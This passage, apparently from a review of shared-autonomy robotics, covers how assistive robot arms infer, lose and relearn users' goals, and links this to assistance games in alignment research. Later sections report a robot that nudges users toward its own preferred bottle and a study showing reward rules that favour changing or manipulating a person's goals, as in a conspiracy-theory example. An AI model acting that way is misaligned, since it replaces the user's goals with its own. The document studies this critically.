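The program's belief in the cup is higher when he wants the object on the far left than when he wants the cup, because pushing far left is such a poor way to reach the plate. In the third row, every push points away from both listed objects, and the belief in the cup still reaches 98%. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, and normalizing discards the fact that none of them explains the input well.

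A switch probability doesn't fix this, because it only moves probability between goals already on the list. With Δ = 0.1, the belief in the third row levels off at 92%. On Jain and Argall's ramp, that gives an α of 0.63 towards a cup the man is steering away from.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, illustrate the problem with a robot arm whose list of goals contained only a notepad and a tape measure. The user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. Because the drawer and the notepad were both in front of the robot, the robot's assistance at first moved its hand the right way, and the program treated the user's steering as evidence that the notepad was the goal. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck between the two commands. This was one illustrative run, so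 it doesn't show how often such deadlocks happen.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, used a simulated JACO arm with two known goals. They tracked the program's belief about the user's goal along an ideal path to a third goal that the program lacked. The belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1. A rule that set the amount of help by this belief would have left the user with no control.

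### Checking whether any goal fits

A program can check whether any of its goals is right before choosing among them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this with the rationality index β. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the program estimates it from the user's inputs, together with the goal. If the estimate is low for every goal, the user's behaviour looks almost random whichever goal the program assumes, which suggests that none of them is right. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but none of the robot's possible objectives refers to the table.

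Zurek and colleagues brought the idea to shared autonomy. Their program estimates a separate β̂ for each goal:

β̂ = t × k / [2 × (λ + excess cost)]

Here t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can move, and λ is a constant that keeps β̂ finite. The excess cost is what the user has wasted if this is the goal. It equals the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost of doing the whole task from the start. If the most likely goal has a β̂ of 1 or less, the user steers alone. If that β̂ is above 1, the assistance weight is α = 1 − 1/β̂.

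The rule simplifies if the cost is the length of the path in steps, the hand moves in two dimensions, the goals are far away and λ is zero. Each step then adds 1 to the path and shortens the remaining distance by c, the cosine of the angle between the movement and the direction of the goal. The excess cost is t × (1 − c), with c averaged over the steps, so β̂ = 1/(1 − c) and α = c. In the table above, someone who heads for the cup gets full help and someone who heads for either of the last two objects gets none. But someone who wants the object on the far left still gets help towards the cup, with α = 0.71.

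A designer can make the check stricter. Doubling the cost of each step halves β̂, so help starts only when c is above 0.5. But this also takes help away from people with poor aim, because a low β̂ can mean either an unlisted goal or a clumsy user. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a program may mistake a missing goal for slight noise, especially if its hypotheses are flexible enough to explain most inputs. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge the opposite mistake, in which a very noisy user who wants a known goal appears to want a new one. That mistake would withdraw help from a user with a tremor, who needs it badly. A tremor scatters pushes to both sides of the cup, while a steady push toward a napkin always misses the cup on the same side. This difference could help separate the two cases, but a single β̂ combines both kinds of error into one number.

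Zurek and colleagues tested the method with eleven people, who used a keyboard to steer the simulated arm. They compared it with no assistance and with a blend that helped more as the hand got closer to the predicted goal. When the right goal was on the program's list, the method and the blend performed about equally well. When the goal was missing, people using the new method pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) than with the blend. The method then did about as well as no assistance, as it should when it detects that the goal is missing. The blend produced more economical motion in a pouring task, but apparently because it held people at the wrong goal, where they couldn't pour.

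None of these tasks included a change of goal. Judging by the formula, one would cause trouble, because the excess cost covers the whole movement since the start. In the two-goal example, suppose A and B lie in opposite directions and the user moves towards A for 20 steps before turning to B. With the simplified rule above, and ignoring the effect of the help on the hand's path, α towards A is still 0.60 after five inputs towards B and 0.33 after ten. It reaches zero after 20, when the path fits neither goal, even though B is on the list and the user is heading straight for it. Help towards B doesn't reach α = 0.5 until 60 inputs after the switch. Judging the fit only on the last second or two of input would avoid most of this problem, but it would cause more false alarms when the user slips.

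### Learning the missing goal

Returning control to the user leaves the task as hard as before. Once every β̂ is below a threshold, Zurek and colleagues' program therefore prompts the user for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list. Their participants gave five demonstrations of each new task. For the new goal position, the learned assistance reduced key presses but not errors, because the task was already easy. For pouring, it reduced effort and made the motion more efficient.

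Jonnavittula and Losey's program learns from ordinary use and keeps no list of goals. They reason that people who live with a robot arm repeat the same tasks, such as opening the fridge, every day. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the movement so far into a few numbers that represent the task. A second, the decoder, turns those numbers and the arm's position into a command. The researchers train both networks to reproduce what the user did before. A third network, the discriminator, estimates how likely the current movement is to resemble anything in the record, and the robot's share of control rises with that estimate. To train the discriminator, the researchers distort recorded movements and use the distorted versions as examples of unfamiliar behaviour.

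Ten people used this system on a real robot arm. It needed about as much human effort as a standard goal-inference method for two goals the robot already had data on. The participants then reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and the researchers retrained the networks after every three attempts. After three to six repetitions, people spent less of the task steering than they did without help. Learning the new tasks didn't make the robot worse at the old ones.

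By the end, one participant gave no input, and the robot kept moving correctly. As in the earlier experiments, if users who had stopped giving input changed their minds, the robot would have no sign of it. Jonnavittula and Losey say their method doesn't account for this change in user behaviour. Each movement in the study also had a single task from start to finish. A movement that starts towards the drawer and then turns towards the cup resembles no recorded movement, so the discriminator would probably return control to the user, even though the robot could help with both tasks.

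### A language model that rewrites the list

Repetition can't help with a napkin the man wants only once. Fu and colleagues instead let a language model propose new goals during the task. They describe their system as a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks something hidden using a changing set of weighted guesses, or particles. Each particle is a possible goal, its weight is the goal's probability, and the language model is the transition model that supplies the next set of particles. A program with a fixed list is the special case in which the transition model runs only once, at the start. GUIDER also builds its list from a camera image, but its goals are objects to grasp, whereas the goals in Fu and colleagues' system can be any action the language model can name.

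The system works as follows.

1. The program turns the camera image into a written description of the objects in the scene.
2. It sends the same request to the language model many times in parallel, with the description and a list of completed and rejected goals. Each answer is an action and an object, such as Open(Oven).
3. It goes through the answers one by one and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the groups cover an estimated 95% of what the language model would propose.
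4. Goals that came up more than once form the new goal set. Each starts with a probability equal to its share of those answers.
5. While the user steers, the program multiplies each goal's probability by exp[β × (cosine + 1)] and normalizes. The cosine compares the user's input, averaged over one second, with the robot's command for that goal. No probability may exceed 0.95, a cap that also limits the detection delay.
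6. If a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, the robot helps with α = 0.1. If the cosine is negative for every goal, the user gets full control, and the next request tells the language model that none of its goals fitted.

The stopping rule in the third step uses the Good–Turing estimator, which infers how much remains unseen from how many things have turned up exactly once:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed once) / (number of answers so far)

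Suppose the robot is holding a sponge, and the first answer is to put it in the microwave. Of the next 19 answers, 11 are to clean the plate and eight are to put the sponge in the sink. The coverage is then 1 − 1/20 = 95%, and the program stops. It drops the microwave and starts with 58% for the plate and 42% for the sink.

This figure measures how well the program has sampled the language model. It does not directly measure anything about the user. If a user does want the sponge in the microwave, perhaps to disinfect it, the rule has just deleted that goal. The rule can also stop very early. If the first two answers agree, no goal has come up exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the list has a single entry. A working system presumably needs a minimum number of answers to prevent this.

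In the two-goal example, both goals are on the list, and the belief in A is at its cap of 0.95 when the user turns to B. Help towards A stops after four inputs, B becomes more likely than A after six, and help towards B starts after nine. The language model may propose a new set of goals before then. As Fu and colleagues describe it, each new set starts from the shares in the fourth step, so earlier joystick evidence doesn't carry over, even for goals that stay on the list. This limits how long an old goal can dominate, but it also discards good evidence about a goal that the user still wants.

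If the new goal is not on the list, the user depends on the release rule until the language model proposes that goal. The rule applies only when the user's input points away from every listed goal, which can be rare. If the cup and the plate are 45° to either side of straight ahead, only a quarter of all directions qualify. If the hand is midway between them, no direction qualifies, because any push away from one is at least partly towards the other. Only the low α then protects the user. The more goals the language model proposes, the less often the release rule can apply.

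The robot also needs a way to carry out each goal on its list. A language model writes a short program, called a skill, for each new goal, using basic functions such as moving the hand to a given position. If no skill exists yet, the robot assumes a straight line to the object. When the user completes or corrects a task, the system stores the movement as a series of waypoints and gives them to the language model the next time it writes that skill. The user always controls the gripper.

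Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people from their campus, who used a joystick to do kitchen-like tasks in three scenes. The comparison included direct teleoperation, CASPER and SAPS, which blended users' commands with those of a pretrained robot model and had users state their goal aloud. For the first two scenes, they trained SAPS on the tasks and gave CASPER and their own system a library of suitable skills. There, their system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of direct teleoperation, but users spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred it overall, and the other preferred direct teleoperation.

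The third scene had no prepared skills. Participants steered the robot through each entire task on the first attempt, and the system learned from that. By the third attempt all of them succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But participants repeated the third scene only with Fu and colleagues' system, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The study supports changing the set of goals during a task. However, the researchers recorded how often the system inferred the right goal, not how long it took to do so after the user switched goals. Participants also worked through assigned tasks, so their goals mostly changed when a subtask ended, and those changes are easier to predict than a change of mind.

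### CASPER: infer, confirm, carry out

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) did poorly in that comparison but had done well in its own. It also drops the fixed list, but its robot adds no motion while the user steers. A vision-language model lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object, leaving out impossible ones, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second model uses recent camera images, with marks on the objects and arrows for the gripper's motion, to pick one pair. The program runs this second step several times in parallel and suggests a pair to the user only if enough of the answers agree. If the user confirms with a key press, the robot carries out the whole skill and then returns control.

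CASPER is meant to use common sense where geometry is misleading. If a user moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a pot, the user probably wants the pot, even if the jar is closer to the laptop. Thirteen able-bodied people tested CASPER on a mobile robot in three tasks of two to five steps, such as going through a door. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
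| Direct teleoperation | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Inference from distance to each object | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian inference from past inputs | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

The two older methods did worse than no help, even though CASPER gave them the right type of action and they only had to choose the object. Inference that uses geometry alone seems poorly suited to long household tasks.

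Several differences between the studies could explain why CASPER inferred the wrong task so often in Fu and colleagues' study. Fu and colleagues ran it on GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, whereas Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model. The robot, tasks and controls also differed, and each trial had to finish within 90 seconds. In the third scene, CASPER had no way to learn the missing skills. Each team also compared its own system with someone else's, which tends to favour the team's own system. Neither result is strong evidence of how CASPER would perform in the other team's setup.

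CASPER has a clear advantage when the user changes goals while steering, because the arm doesn't pull towards the old goal and a wrong inference only interrupts the user. The inference can still lag behind the change. In Liu and colleagues' offline tests, longer histories of the user's steering gave better predictions, but just after a switch a long history mostly reflects the old goal. Agreement between the parallel answers doesn't guard against this, because one model produces them all from the same images and they can share the same mistake.

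### Copilots that never name a goal

Another group of systems avoids the list by correcting each command without inferring what it is for. In this literature, the user is the pilot and the program is the copilot. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, built one from a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. They trained it to remove noise from the actions of an expert, with the expert's goal hidden. In use, the copilot first adds noise to the pilot's command:

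noisy command = √ā × pilot's command + √(1 − ā) × random noise

The network then removes the noise, which moves the command towards an action the expert might have taken in the same situation. The number ā falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. A setting γ between 0 and 1 determines how much noise the copilot adds. The command hardly changes when γ is small, but at γ = 1 none of it is left and the copilot performs a random expert action.

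Such a copilot uses only the current command and the robot's current state. It has no belief about the goal to revise, so when the man turns from the cup to the plate, his first push towards the plate counts as much as if he had never wanted the cup.

The copilot also loses the benefits of memory. It can't combine twenty weak hints into one confident guess, and it can only guess how to finish a movement that the user has stopped commanding. Yoneda and colleagues show this guessing in a simulation with one goal on the left and one on the right, where the pilot always wanted the left one. A moderate γ took the pilot there more often and more smoothly, but as γ approached 1, the trips split evenly between the two goals. *FlashBack* (2025), which presents a faster copilot of this kind, also notes that diffusion copilots are prone to ignoring the user's input.

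With a suitable γ, assistance can improve performance substantially. When seventeen people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a randomly placed pad, assistance raised their success rate from 1.8% to 32.4%. When people used a real robot arm to put a disc on one of two posts, it raised the success rate from 89% to 100% and cut the average number of steps per trial by about a third.

Even a robot that keeps no belief about the goal can still favour the old one because of where the hand is. If the hand is beside the cup, most expert movements from there presumably end in grasping the cup, so the network may turn a push towards the plate into a grasp of the cup. A switch also tends to put the robot in situations that the demonstrations lack, since an expert who wants the plate doesn't go to the cup first. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), a later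 account of the diffusion copilot, lists this mismatch between the pilot's situations and the expert's as a limitation that the method does not address.

A set of demonstrations can also act as a closed list of goals. Yoneda and colleagues assume that whatever the pilot wants occurs somewhere in the demonstrations. If no demonstration includes opening a drawer, the copilot will change movements towards the drawer into ones more like those it was shown. Fu and colleagues raise the same objection to this whole group of methods, including newer ones that use flow models, a related type of generative network.

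In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) made the copilot intervene less. Their program estimates the value of the pilot's action and the copilot's action for every possible goal, assuming that an expert takes over afterwards. It uses the copilot's action only if that action is better for every goal, and otherwise leaves the pilot's action unchanged.

This rule handles a goal switch without detecting it. If the man makes the best possible move for the plate, the copilot can't overrule him, however long he was heading for the cup, because no other action would be better for the plate. But the rule helps only with mistakes that are bad for every goal. When he is midway between the cup and the plate, the copilot would never help him reach either, because every move towards one takes him away from the other.

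The protection also depends on the set of possible goals. If the set contains only the cup and the plate, a push towards a napkin behind the hand is a bad move for reaching either, and the copilot could replace the push entirely. McMahan and colleagues address this by treating the positions the robot could reach next as the possible goals. In a simulated reaching task, a pilot who often acted at random hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with help based on the true goals and 2.9 with help based on the reachable positions. With an ordinary diffusion copilot, which corrects every action, the pilot hit none.

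Eight people then played the landing game. They succeeded in 14.0% of attempts without help, 68.2% with the ordinary copilot and 91.7% with the selective one. The ordinary copilot prevented more crashes, but in 13.8% of attempts it kept the craft from landing before time ran out, and in another 14.4% the craft landed in the wrong place. The game suits the selective rule well because tipping over is bad wherever the pilot wants to land. Reaching across a table involves fewer mistakes that are bad whatever the goal.

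A similar division of labour works for fine assembly. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a copilot adds small corrections to the user's commands. When the user wants to pick up a peg, the copilot steadies the gripper above it. The user decides when to grasp and what to do next, so the copilot doesn't have to predict the next step.

Some systems called "copilots" do infer the user's goal. Johannes Lee and colleagues built one in 2025 for a brain–computer interface that reads brain activity through a cap of electrodes. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a camera-based program infers what the user intends and helps to steer a cursor or a robot arm. Three participants with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down were all faster with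 the copilot. The paralysed participant used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do without the copilot. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that he had a 93% success rate with the copilot and hit cursor targets 3.9 times as fast as without it.

Some inference about the goal is hard to avoid with signals this noisy, because a single command carries little information. But inference also exposes the user to the risk that the new goal may not be on the robot's list, or that the robot may detect the change late. The review names unknown targets and changing conditions as subjects for future work. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee expects copilots based on more general models to be better at inferring intent and adapting in real time.

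The experiments with these copilots didn't test what happens when a user changes goals partway through a trial. Yoneda and colleagues and McMahan and colleagues drew a new goal for each trial and kept it until the end, while Lee's participants worked through prescribed targets and blocks. A small change to the spacecraft game, moving the landing pad halfway through the descent, would show whether a copilot without a belief about the goal follows the pilot at once or keeps steering toward the old pad because of the craft's position and speed.

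## How goal tracking relates to assistance games

In shared autonomy, the robot's sole purpose is to serve the user's goal, but only the user has direct access to that goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI alignment, introduced a general model of this situation. Later papers usually call the model an assistance game.

### One reward and two players

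An assistance game has a human player and a robot player. Before play starts, the initial state of the world and a reward parameter θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state s and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. Because the reward is shared, the robot does better if it learns more about θ, so it doesn't need a separate reward for learning.

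| Assistance game | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|
| State s | Positions of the arm and the objects |
| Human's action | Joystick input |
| Robot's action | Motion of the arm that the program chooses |
| Parameter θ | The user's goal |
| Shared reward | The cost of the task for that goal, with a minus sign |
| Starting probabilities of θ | The belief before the first input |

Goal tracking is close enough to an assistance game that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists Dragan and Srinivasa's blending paper and the first version of hindsight optimization among earlier work on small assistance games.

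Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players lose nothing if the robot reduces the history to a belief about θ and acts on that belief and the current state. Designers of shared-autonomy programs take this for granted. So both kinds of robot treat the person's actions as evidence and act on the resulting probabilities. Both also have reason to hold back when the likely goals call for different motions and a mistake would have serious consequences.

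### The hidden-goal problem

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) presents an older model that treats the person as part of the environment. In this model, called a hidden-goal decision problem, the user's goal stays fixed for the whole episode, and the user follows a set policy for it, which may be poor. The assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. Most shared-autonomy systems fit this model better than they fit assistance games, because they don't model the user as responding to the robot.

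Even this simpler problem is hard. Fern and Tadepalli prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect. General problems with hidden state become easier in that case, but this one remains unpredictable because the user chooses actions at random.

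The proof in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The user's secret goal is one clause of a long formula. The user and assistant take turns setting variables, the user at random, and the assistant succeeds if the secret clause ends up true. The user's moves reveal nothing about the clause until the end, so the assistant has to find settings that make every clause true. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological. By contrast, a user pushing a joystick towards a cup reveals the goal during the movement.

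They therefore also study a milder problem, in which the assistant offers one action at each step, such as opening a door. The user accepts the offer if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. A simple greedy assistant does well here. It tracks the goals consistent with everything the user has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their starting probabilities.

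Every rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the goals still possible. If the offer suited goals with half of that probability or more, the rejection rules them out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the action the user chose instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. A goal with starting probability P(g) can therefore remain possible after at most −log₂ P(g) rejections. The average of this limit over the goals is the entropy of the starting probabilities, so the assistant can expect at most that many rejections. With 16 equally likely goals, the limit is four. In some problems, no assistant can average fewer than half as many.

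That proof assumes a fixed goal, but the argument extends to goal switches if the assistant restores the full list whenever nothing on it fits. The list can only become empty if the user has switched goals since it was last full. With n equally likely goals and k switches, the user then rejects at most (k + 1) × log₂ n + k suggestions, or nine for 16 goals and one switch. This guarantee holds only if the user never makes a mistake, since one mistake can remove the true goal from the list. Wrong help must also be harmless, which is nearly true of a system like CASPER that suggests an action and waits for a key press, but not of an arm that pulls towards the cup.

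### Learning first or helping meanwhile

The usual alternative to an assistance game is reward learning, in which the machine first learns what the person wants and then acts on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version of this as a two-phase game. The human demonstrates in the first phase, and the robot acts alone in the second. Because the robot gets no more evidence in the second phase, it does best by maximizing the reward for its average estimate of θ.

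Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in 2020. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that comparison as showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than conventional reward learning does. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2020 work for another result. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant for it is a POMDP, the kind of decision problem that Javdani and colleagues used for shared autonomy.

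An assistant in an assistance game, like a robot that uses hindsight optimization, can help before it has determined whether the user wants the cup or the plate. This gives it an advantage over a robot that learns the goal first and then acts. The advantage grows when the user changes his mind, because the robot that learns first cannot detect after its learning phase that he now wants the plate.

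### Users who teach

Assistance games differ from most shared-autonomy systems mainly in what they assume about the person. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user doesn't respond to the assistance, and they acknowledge that this leaves the system to do all the inference. In an assistance game, the human may choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about making paperclips and staples. A person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one item of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then probably make 90 staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person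 loses 0.02 on their own items but gains about four from the robot's. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

Teaching the robot can take even less effort with a joystick. In the example with the cup 45° to the left and the plate 45° to the right, pushing left and pushing forward bring the hand equally close to the cup. A user who ignores the robot does either, but one who wants to be understood always pushes left, because a forward push doesn't help the robot tell which object the user wants. With the same filter as before, this raises the average evidence per push from 0.43 to 1.41, and the program reaches 95% after three pushes instead of about seven. The same habit would also help the program detect a change of goal sooner.

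A robot can also be too rigid to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and two blocks already stand one on the other. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that models the person as building alone gives this move a probability of 1 under A and ½ under B, so a belief b in shape A becomes

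2b / (1 + b)

If b was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, so the robot completes shape B. Putting the block on top would also have led to B, so the person has no move that produces the right shape. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because both moves are already perfectly rational for B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person is trying to teach it their goal. Someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot infers A from a block placed at the side. It can then identify the correct goal in a single step, whatever it believed at first, provided that each goal has some action that can come to signal it.

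In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's work, the person's goal never changes. But a person who switches from B to A when the robot is already 70% sure of B is in the same position as one who faces a robot with a bad starting belief. Reading inputs as deliberate signals could therefore help with goal switches too. Earlier alignment research objected that this approach depends on the person trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds better to people's cues even if its model of the person is inaccurate. A robot that responds more strongly to every input, though, also responds more strongly to the slips of a user with a tremor.

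How well a robot learns from a person also depends on how much noise it expects in their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a teacher who steered a robot around a map to show it where the rewards were. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. The robot learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. When it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards had the same best path, so the teacher couldn't show which one was right. This gives designers a reason to avoid extreme values of the rationality index β, regardless of how noisy the user really is.

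### A goal that moves by itself

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. If the goal can switch at random, independently of the robot's actions, the model only needs an added transition probability P(θ′ | θ) at each step. For a user with a fixed policy, the problem is still a POMDP with the same hidden states, one for each combination of world state and goal. The robot's best belief update is then the switching filter.

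Letting the goal change has more effect on the robot's reasons for waiting. The robot can become so nearly certain of a fixed goal that no further input is worth waiting for, but if the goal can change, some uncertainty always returns.

Suppose the hand is midway between the cup and the plate, ten steps from each. Going to the wrong one first costs L = 20 extra steps. The robot can commit now to the likelier object or wait one step, at a cost of c = 1, for a firm push that points to the user's goal 95% of the time. If p is the belief in the likelier goal and q is the reliability of the push, the expected gain from waiting is

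L × max(0, q − p) − c

The maximum is there because a push can't help if the robot would make the same choice whichever way the push pointed. The table shows the two-goal example after the man has steered towards the cup, goal A, for 20 steps. It doesn't account for any goal switch after the next input.

| Filter | Belief in the cup before the next input | Expected loss if it commits | Expected loss if it waits |
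|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 99.995% | 0.001 steps | 1.001 steps |
| Δ = 0.01 | 97.5% | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Δ = 0.1 | 78.7% | 4.3 steps | 2.0 steps |

The robot has a reason to wait here only if it uses the filter with Δ = 0.1. In general, the prediction step leaves a probability of at most 1 − Δ on any goal, so waiting is worthwhile whenever q is above 1 − Δ + c/L, however long the user has pursued the old goal. With Δ = 0.01, one push towards the plate couldn't change the robot's choice, but two could. The robot would then benefit from waiting for one push, and for a second if the first points to the plate, provided that a mistake were worse than a delay of about 53 steps. That might be true if the robot were about to pour something. With a fixed-goal filter, the value of waiting keeps shrinking as the man continues to steer towards the cup, and the robot becomes less likely to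 be ready for him to change his mind.

A shared arm can usually keep moving while it waits for more input. If both objects are ahead, for example, it can move forward, so c is close to zero.

### A goal that the robot moves

The simple extension stops working when the robot's actions affect the user's goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues include this effect in the transition model, where the user's adaptability determines how likely they are to switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. The model assumes that users remember only one step, so the robot uses only its own latest action to judge which goal it seems to be pursuing. It tracks the user's goal and adaptability together, with five possible levels of adaptability from 0 to 1.

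The robot received 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and it lost 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement with the user. About three steps of disagreement cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage, so insisting on it is worthwhile only if brief.

Of the 16 people who worked with this robot in the experiment, 12 steered at least once to the bottle it favoured, and 9 did so in their last trial. Only one of those who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to the robot. Two of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference changed bottles. Trust in the persuasive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was not significantly below trust in the robot that followed people's preferences and was well above trust in a robot that always followed its own preference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports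 better performance with comparable trust in joint manipulation and social navigation.

The researchers first asked each participant which bottle to take, and then made the other one the better choice. The bottles stood symmetrically, and the extra point for the better one existed only in the program. So the study shows that many people will go along with a robot that insists, after hearing that it "has a mind of its own", but it can't show that they were better off. In the simulations, some users who never adapt still ended up at the robot's bottle. They had pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot recognized them as stubborn, it was already close to its own choice.

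Whether this counts as assistance depends on what θ represents. If the man wants to clear the table without dropping anything, the choice of bottle is only a means to that goal, and a robot with better information about the weights serves the goal by steering him to the lighter bottle. If he simply wants the left bottle first, the robot is replacing his goal with its own, even though his joystick inputs are the same in both cases.

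### Whose goal should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the person's reward parameter can change at each step, and the machine's action can affect the change. Ordinary decision problems have one reward function to maximize. In this model, the person may rate the same course of action differently at the start and at the end, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rating is right.

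Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing. The table applies them to a case where the user first wants the left bottle, but the robot could lead the user to want the right one.

| Rule | Which goal judges the robot | With the two bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each moment, the goal the user has then | Leads him to the right if his later approval outweighs his early resistance |
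| Final | The goal at the end judges everything | Leads him to whichever goal is easiest to satisfy |
| Initial | The goal at the start judges everything | Fetches the left bottle, even if he changes his mind unprompted |
| Natural shifts | The goals he would have had without the robot | Fetches the left bottle, unless he was likely to change anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The current goal, but the robot may not affect how goals develop | Helps only in ways that leave his goal alone |
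| Myopic | The current goal judges the next step only | Helps step by step, without planning to change him |
| Privileged | One goal that the designer selects | Leads him to the right if the designer rates it higher |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every goal he could have must rate the result at least as good as no help | Gives only help that suits both bottles |

They find fault with all eight. The real-time rule can reward a robot for changing the person, even though it looks like the most natural rule for a robot that tracks goals. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, every later one at +100, so over more than two steps the best policy under this rule is to convert him. They also prove, for problems with two reward functions, that if the person would be easier to please after the change, the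 real-time rule favours causing it over a long enough period. Short planning periods remove some of these incentives but leave others, such as the incentive to offer clickbait, which earns reward immediately and reduces trust later.

The last rule is the most cautious and often permits only inaction. On a tabletop, it can permit some movement. If both bottles are ahead, moving the hand forward suits either goal, and only the sideways movement depends on which bottle the user wants.

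The choice is much easier when the robot did not cause the switch. The constrained rule then excludes nothing, so under it, as under the real-time rule, the robot serves the user's current goal. This also seems right for a reach that lasts a few seconds. The man who turns from the cup to the plate is present and has given up nothing of lasting importance. Under the initial rule, the robot would keep helping him toward the cup, as a robot with a fixed-goal filter does until it detects the switch. The case for serving an earlier goal is stronger if the person meant it to bind him later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a woman asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and then makes one.

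The robot's motion helps show whether the robot or the user caused a change of goal. Suppose a user has an adaptability of 0.5 per step and a 0.01 probability of changing his mind unprompted. If he turns to the right-hand bottle while the arm is pulling right, the robot's influence is the likelier cause by about 50 to 1. If he turns to the plate while the arm is pulling towards the cup, he can't be following the robot. So when the robot lags behind and pulls towards the old goal, which is the usual failure in shared autonomy, the new goal is most clearly the user's own.

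A user's switch to the goal the robot is already moving toward deserves more suspicion. In Aronson and Admoni's experiment with gaze control, some participants gave up on the cup they wanted and took the one the robot was heading for. Experimenters who record only whether the robot reached the user's last stated goal are applying the final rule, which counts those trials as successes. Asking for the goal both before and after the trial would reveal these switches.

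### Assistance games at scale

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made assistance games much larger and given them better guarantees, but it has not tested an assistant on a goal that changes partway through a task.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied the largest assistance game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier work. Each goal is a house in the building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places that can each hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the human player sees the plan. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed, mostly learning to build almost nothing, because early guesses tend to be wrong and lose points. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the block at each place and the human's next action, and a tree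 search uses these predictions to plan.

With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. Players were impressed by how it responded to corrections, such as removing the remaining wrong blocks after a player broke one or two.

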